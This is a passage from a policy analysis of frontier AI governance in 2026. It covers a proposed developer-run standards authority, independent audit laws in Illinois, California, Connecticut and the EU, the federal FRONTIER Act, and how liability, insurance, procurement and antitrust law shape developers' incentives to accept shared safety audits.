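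A scheme can remove this part of the barrier fairly easily by charging according to size. Thomas suggests a levy on the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would also give each developer less influence over the body's budget. Hassabis's plan exempts models below the frontier, so most startups would face no fees or delays.

The cost of delay is harder to share among developers. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a 30-day wait would cost its developer $300 million, three times the body's payroll in the example. The cost would be smaller if the developer used that time for its own final checks. But a developer about to be overtaken would lose much more from the wait than from the fee, and a levy would not offset that loss.

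### Trust

Civil-society groups doubt that developers will follow rules they write for themselves. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them. The same three companies plan to found the authority. Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, have also criticised the industry's self-policing.

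This record is an argument for a common standard, but against a body that the three companies control. A company can quietly rewrite its own policy, but it would need others to agree before it could change a shared one. How much this protects the standard depends on who the others are. If the three companies held all the votes, they could agree to relax the standard whenever it became inconvenient for all of them.

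Independent board members could make that harder. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, and Thomas recommends a similar balance for AI. He would also require each new independent member to win a majority of both the industry members and the existing independent members. This should produce members whom both sides respect, but with ten industry seats, any five industry members could block a candidate they considered too strict.

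Government oversight would reassure some critics and worry others. TechCentral describes the fear that a federally backed body would leave Washington in control. In the autumn, the administration asked staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre to report informally to a White House office, according to former officials who spoke to Associated Press. Some critics worried that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought the connection might bring it more money. A foreign government might hesitate to rely on a credential if it suspected that the president could influence the result.

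A private authority would avoid that suspicion, but nobody above it could correct its mistakes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that letting developers police their own models weakens independent checks on systems that can do real harm. As a middle course, several governments could observe the authority's audits and publish their disagreements, but no single government would have a veto.

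### Who writes the standard

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

Suppose the threshold for a frontier model is a score of 60 on the authority's benchmarks. The founders' models score 70, 72 and 75, a rival's scores 65 and a startup's scores 55, so the rival has to go through the review and the startup doesn't. If the founders lowered the threshold to 50, the startup would also have to wait 30 days for each release. If they raised it to 68, the rival could release its models without waiting. The founders would therefore have a commercial reason to prefer the lower threshold, even if they also had a good safety reason for it.

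Thomas would therefore leave the threshold to the government agency that supervises the body. Google suggests starting with a simple limit on the computation used in training, then replacing it with a measure of what models can do. Google acknowledges that a computing limit is a poor guide to danger, but such a limit is harder to adjust in a way that singles out one competitor.

The contents of the standard raise the same problem. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google's June paper recommends rules and also helps define what counts as an AI problem. Google reserves its special regulator for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leaves matters such as chatbots' effects on children to ordinary law. A narrow scope has some merit, because auditors may do worse work if they have to check everything.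 But a developer could then hold a safety credential while its chatbot gave children harmful advice, and parents might easily misunderstand what the credential covered.

Developers of open models have the most reason to want to help write the rules. They can't add filters to copies that people have already downloaded, or take those copies back, so a rule that requires repairs after release is much harder for them to follow. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. Broad access lets more researchers find faults, but it also lets attackers remove the safeguards.

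Hassabis would include representatives of open-source developers on the body's board, while Thomas would give companies that deploy open models no role in it. Under Thomas's plan, a company that runs an open model for customers would have to declare that it hadn't weakened the safeguards, and the government could keep a public list of models that had passed its tests. This would put the duty on a company that can carry it out, but it also confirms the fear that others will write the rules for open models.

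Chinese developers would face a similar exclusion. Hassabis wants the tests to apply to every frontier model regardless of origin, but TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese companies submit. Thomas would keep foreign companies off the board and have cloud providers refuse models that hadn't passed. In the long run, Thomas and Google both favour agreements between countries to accept one another's tests. American and Chinese officials would then have to agree only on what makes a test good enough, though each would still have to trust the other's testers.

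Cohere's decision to sign the Paris call supports Gomez's claim that he objects to who writes the rules and not to rules in general, but only weakly, because the call is much less demanding than a 30-day review and has no known penalties. A better test would be an offer of a seat on the authority's board, on condition of undergoing the same audits as the founders.

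## How law, insurance and procurement change the incentives

The voluntary agreements of 2026 let developers stay out of a common audit, or drop out later, with few consequences. Legislators, insurers and large customers could change that by penalising developers without an audit, rewarding those with one, or making it legally safer for rivals to cooperate on a standard. In the five-developer example, even a modest penalty or subsidy could make universal adoption stable.

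### Audits that the law requires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York also have laws on frontier AI, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither requires an audit. The Illinois requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

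Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, although the developer may make it read documents on site without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

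The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, mainly the duty to publish and follow its own safety framework. The act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights, but lets the developer set the thresholds. This may reward vague promises. Suppose one developer promises 20 days of tests for every model and once manages only 15, while another promises "appropriate" tests and spends two days on them. Illinois can fine the first developer for breaking its framework, but the auditor may find that the second complied.

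The fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A moderate (AAL-2) audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer would save little by complying. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than an hour and a half. The embarrassment of openly breaking the law probably matters more than the fines. But the audit happens once a year and doesn't hold up a release, so it is much less of a burden than a review before launch.

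The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

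The developer picks the evaluator here too, and reports the results to the European Commission's AI Office, which doesn't issue a certificate. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta declined, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 200 times the highest fine in Illinois. However, the fine is for breaching the act, and skipping an outside test isn't necessarily a breach.

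### Recognition without a duty

California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that help create auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

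A voluntary audit helps a developer a little in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause applies whatever the auditor found, so a bad report could presumably help the person suing.

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from liability if they met an approved private body's standards, according to LawAI. LawAI wrote that the bill had failed, but legislators later passed it without the shield. In Connecticut's pilot, which became law in May, a certificate would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Fathom, the nonprofit behind the original California bill, has argued for a *rebuttable presumption*, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*. Under that rule, a court would assume that a certified company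 had met a heightened standard of care unless the other side proved otherwise.

These rewards differ widely in value. In a hypothetical $100 million lawsuit that a developer has a 40% chance of losing without an audit, a full shield from liability is worth $40 million to the developer. A presumption in its favor that cuts the chance of losing to 25% is worth $15 million. If the audit is only relevant evidence and cuts the chance to 38%, it is worth $2 million, which may barely cover the audit fee.

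A bigger reward would attract more developers, but it would also make a certificate from a lenient IVO more valuable. A liability shield also reduces the share of the harm that a developer pays for, so the developer has less reason to be careful. California's modest reward mostly avoids these problems, but it will probably attract few frontier developers by itself.

The other California law concerns the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the state must open a public registry by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not sell or carry out the audits that the law covers. People will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and the state can remove offenders. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they audit it. An earlier version also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, which would have done more to stop an auditor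 from going easy on a future employer. To register, auditors mainly have to pay a fee and supply information, so registration may be weak evidence of an auditor's skill.

Connecticut's pilot, by contrast, is meant to ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to a summary from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). A customer might therefore learn from its certificate that a chatbot handles personal data lawfully, but not whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack.

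### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill that would require two kinds of assessment. One is a yearly audit of whether a frontier developer follows its own framework. It would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. This audit is close to the Illinois one, except that the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework.

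A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and precautions are good enough, and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for a softer version first. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

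Under the bill, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the IVO wide discretion. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected harm is $10 billion and the developer passes, but at 10% it is $100 billion and the developer fails. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened, and the developer would choose which of them to use.

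The penalty could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, or $365 million over a year, which would matter even to the largest developers. But the bill may not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it in committee in September 2026, and it will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

### One credential or several

The table compares the measures and gives their status as of September 2026.

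| Measure | Who it covers | Who picks the assessor | What the developer gains or risks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developer, which pays | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Law; audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Developer | A way to show compliance with the AI Act | In use |
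| California SB 813 | Companies that volunteer | Developer, which may pay | Evidence in court | Law; criteria due by January 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | Companies that volunteer | Typically the developer, which pays | Some help in court | Law; room for up to five IVOs |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Frontier developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI | Developer, which may pay | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Bill |
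| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Frontier developers that spend at least $10 billion on AI | Developer | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Bill |

The American texts have much in common. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use the same computing threshold, define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words and have almost identical clauses on the auditor's competence and fee. Illinois would accept a federal audit that is at least as strict as its own. California's agency must, as far as practicable, let companies reuse suitable audits. DLA Piper (2026) already sees a de facto national standard emerging for what developers must disclose.

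The FRONTIER Act would go further and replace the state rules. One clause would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic risk, including audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the clause targets the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Act's supporters want to avoid what Representative Scott Peters called a "fifty-state patchwork" (quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte).

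But similar rules for auditors don't produce a single credential, because the auditors assess different things. An auditor in Illinois would decide whether the hypothetical developer Northlake kept its own promises. A federal IVO would decide whether Northlake's precautions were adequate. An IVO in Connecticut might check its product against privacy law, and a European evaluator might report how its model performed on a set of tests. One team could save money by gathering much of the evidence in a single visit, but a bank would still have four statements to interpret. California could add more, since each IVO there proposes its own methods.

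Developers could make these audits comparable without waiting for a new law. Illinois requires each developer's framework to describe how it incorporates industry best practices, and an auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic copied the same minimum tests and thresholds into their frameworks, Illinois auditors would check all three companies against them, and the state could fine any that fell short. The planned Standards Authority could write these shared tests and thresholds. Its certificate would not replace the Illinois audit, because the state's clause on equivalent rules covers only federal laws, regulations and guidance.

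Illinois audits start in 2028 and California's registry in 2029, so developers and auditors have some time to adopt a shared standard first. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". More rules may follow, and a standard already in use by then could become the focal point for legislators who have to choose one.

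### Who should hire the assessor

Under each of these measures the developer picks its own assessor, the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. LawAI objects to the IVO laws on this ground, because verifiers compete for developers' business. It still accepts much of the case for private verifiers, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed under the name "regulatory markets". That case rests on legislators understanding frontier AI less well than the laboratories do, and on rules fixed in advance going out of date.

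Supporters of IVOs reply that the government would discipline them. Fathom points out that the FRONTIER Act would hold developers and verifiers to one public standard, let licensed verifiers compete to improve their methods, and allow the government to revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves inadequate. The bill would also require an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry and to report its funding sources. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department.

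The threat of revoking an IVO's licence can deter careless auditing, but like the vigilant incentive in Bova's model, it works only if the government finds out what the IVO missed. Revocation would also be awkward if only two or three IVOs were licensed and the law required the largest developers to have one.

The bill may push some IVOs towards too many warnings. If a model that an IVO has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, the IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to carry out. A cautious IVO could protect itself by listing 200 possible faults in every report, which is better than reporting none but would make the few serious ones easy to miss.

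A commentary in Fortune (2026) defends the FRONTIER Act by comparing it to financial audits, noting that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean report. But those companies hire and pay their auditors, which makes the comparison less reassuring. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States added a regulator that inspects the auditors' work. The equivalent for AI would be an accreditor that repeats part of each audit.

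LawAI's alternative is to require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers lose money if they underestimate the risk. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and thinks the chance of a full loss is 1% a year. It would need to charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If the chance is really 5%, an insurer charging $10 million loses $40 million a year on average. It would therefore have good reason to spend a few million dollars on a demanding audit. An IVO that made the same mistake would keep its fee, at least until the mistake was discovered.

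This argument is strong when losses are small enough for insurers to pay. If a disaster did $100 billion of damage, the insurer in the example would bear only 1% of the cost, and the rest would fall on the developer or the victims. Developers could also shop for insurers. If five insurers put the chance of a loss at between 1% and 5%, the developer will tend to buy from the one with the lowest estimate, which may be the one that has underestimated the danger most. A car insurer would soon learn of such an error from claims, but a frontier AI insurer might collect premiums for a decade first.

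A scheme could separate the two jobs by having the insurer, or preferably the government, choose the IVO. The FRONTIER Act already has the government license IVOs, so letting it assign them too would be a small change to the text, although developers would probably resist it. Even without that change, under the bill the federal audit office would report to Congress every year on how independent the IVOs are.

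### When insurance would pay for a credential

Many insurers are moving away from AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of policy clauses that exclude AI losses and notes a lack of data on the frequency and size of these losses. It proposes a national database of AI incidents and a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers, like the one for nuclear accidents. It also recommends that governments license IVOs. On this view, insurers need independent verifiers before they can price the risk, which is in tension with LawAI's hope that insurers could replace those verifiers.

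Insurance gives a developer a financial reason to get a credential only if the developer wants or needs cover and the discount exceeds the cost of the audit. If the audit costs $2 million, the discount must be more than 20% on a $10 million premium, or more than 4% on a $50 million premium. Mandatory insurance would help because every developer would have to pay a premium that an audit could reduce.

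The insurer also needs a reason to believe that credential holders cause fewer losses, which is hard to establish with so few frontier developers. Suppose five holders each have a 1% chance of a major loss every year and five other developers each have a 2% chance. After 20 years the insurer would expect one loss among the holders and two among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would have to rely on engineers' judgement instead of its claims record. The nuclear insurer that linked its premiums to inspection grades was owned by the utilities and had detailed reports to rely on.

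Insurers could learn fairly quickly from claims for everyday losses whether a certificate such as AIUC-1, which covers AI agents, deserves a discount. If 2% of 1,000 companies with a certified agent make a claim in a year, and 4% of 1,000 other companies do, the insurer sees about 20 claims against 40. Insurers may never learn from claims whether a credential for catastrophic risks deserves a discount. A federal backstop, under which the government pays for the worst outcomes, could persuade them to cover such risks anyway, but it would also give them less reason to check whether developers have prevented those outcomes.

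### Whether buyers ask for one

Miles Brundage told Fortune (2026) that large companies might demand audits to be sure that the models they buy work as promised and have no serious hidden risks, and he suggested that insurers or investors could force developers to get audited. So far, there is little public evidence that customers insist on an independent safety audit before they buy from a frontier developer, and they can't require a shared credential because nobody issues one yet. The funders of Brundage's nonprofit, AVERI, include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, the firm behind AIUC-1.

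Public contracts can pay for audits that run alongside a developer's work, but one state spends far too little to make a developer delay a release. Suppose a state spends $30 million a year on a developer's products, of which $6 million is profit, and asks for a yearly audit that costs $2 million. The developer should agree, because it would still make $4 million. If the state instead asked it to delay each new model by 30 days at a cost of $10 million a day, each delay would cost $300 million, and the developer would give up the contract.

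Procurement rules might also outlast the state audit laws. According to Trahan's summary, the FRONTIER Act would preserve states' rules on what they buy and use. Illinois could lose its power to require audits of every large developer but still refuse to buy from one that had no audit. If several states named the same credential in their contracts, they would increase its value to developers without passing an AI safety law.

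### What rivals may agree on

Competing developers that write a standard together may face scrutiny under competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts condemn some of these agreements, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows those whose benefits reach consumers, if the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains.

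The danger to developers varies with what they agree to do.

| Joint act | Legal risk | What lowers or raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Write common tests and a voluntary standard | Fairly low in both places | Lower if rivals can take part and the criteria are objective and public |
| Share findings about dangers and incidents | Moderate | Higher if the findings reveal launch dates or unreleased products |
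| Agree to delay or pause models | High | Courts may treat a pause as an agreement to restrict output |
| Refuse to deal with developers that lack the credential | High | Higher still if competitors control who gets it |

In 1961 the US Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit by Radiant Burners, a maker of gas burners, to proceed. The company alleged that a trade association had denied its product a seal of approval after subjective tests influenced by its competitors, and that gas utilities then refused to supply gas for it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a credential and jointly pressed cloud companies to drop any model without it, an excluded rival could make a similar complaint. A cloud company that decided by itself to drop such models would face much less legal risk.

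Agreed pauses are the hardest case because they could be the most useful safety measure but are also the easiest to challenge in court. Under the plan Felstead examines, a developer whose model failed a safety threshold would tell its competitors, and all of them would stop work until they had dealt with the danger. A court could see this as companies agreeing to produce less. The power to coordinate a slowdown is therefore the legally riskiest part of the standards body Hassabis proposed.

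Uncertainty about antitrust law may be enough to discourage cooperation. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their joint tests in 2025 to public models because they feared that testing unreleased ones would draw regulators' attention. This is a guess, since both companies also had commercial reasons to hide their unreleased models from each other. But Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how laboratories can work together on safety standards.

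American officials have sent mixed signals. In December 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies without the "safety zones" the guidelines had described. Andrew Ferguson, who later became chair of the Federal Trade Commission, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the White House told three competing developers to agree on standards, and the Accord commits its signatories to meet for that purpose. This informal encouragement makes a federal case over a common standard less likely, but it doesn't give the developers immunity. State attorneys general and excluded rivals can also sue, and the European Commission doesn't have to follow the White House.

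Felstead sets out several remedies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint ventures and limits damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The law excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow short, reviewable pauses after a specific danger appears. Congress could also copy the exemption it created in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. It would be quicker for the antitrust agencies to issue new guidelines, or for developers to ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

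A shared audit credential probably doesn't need an exemption if the developers keep to the first row of the table. They would agree on the tests, an independent body would run them and keep each company's secrets from the others, and any developer could apply. A model that failed would not get the credential, but its developer would still decide when to release it, and each buyer would decide whether to accept the model. The developers would be sensible to ask the Justice Department for a review as a precaution.

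An antitrust exemption for binding pauses would carry its own risk, because companies could use a safety pause to protect their profits or hold back a smaller rival. A government order avoids this problem because the developers don't have to agree with each other. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension would last 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one, and the developer could challenge the order in court.
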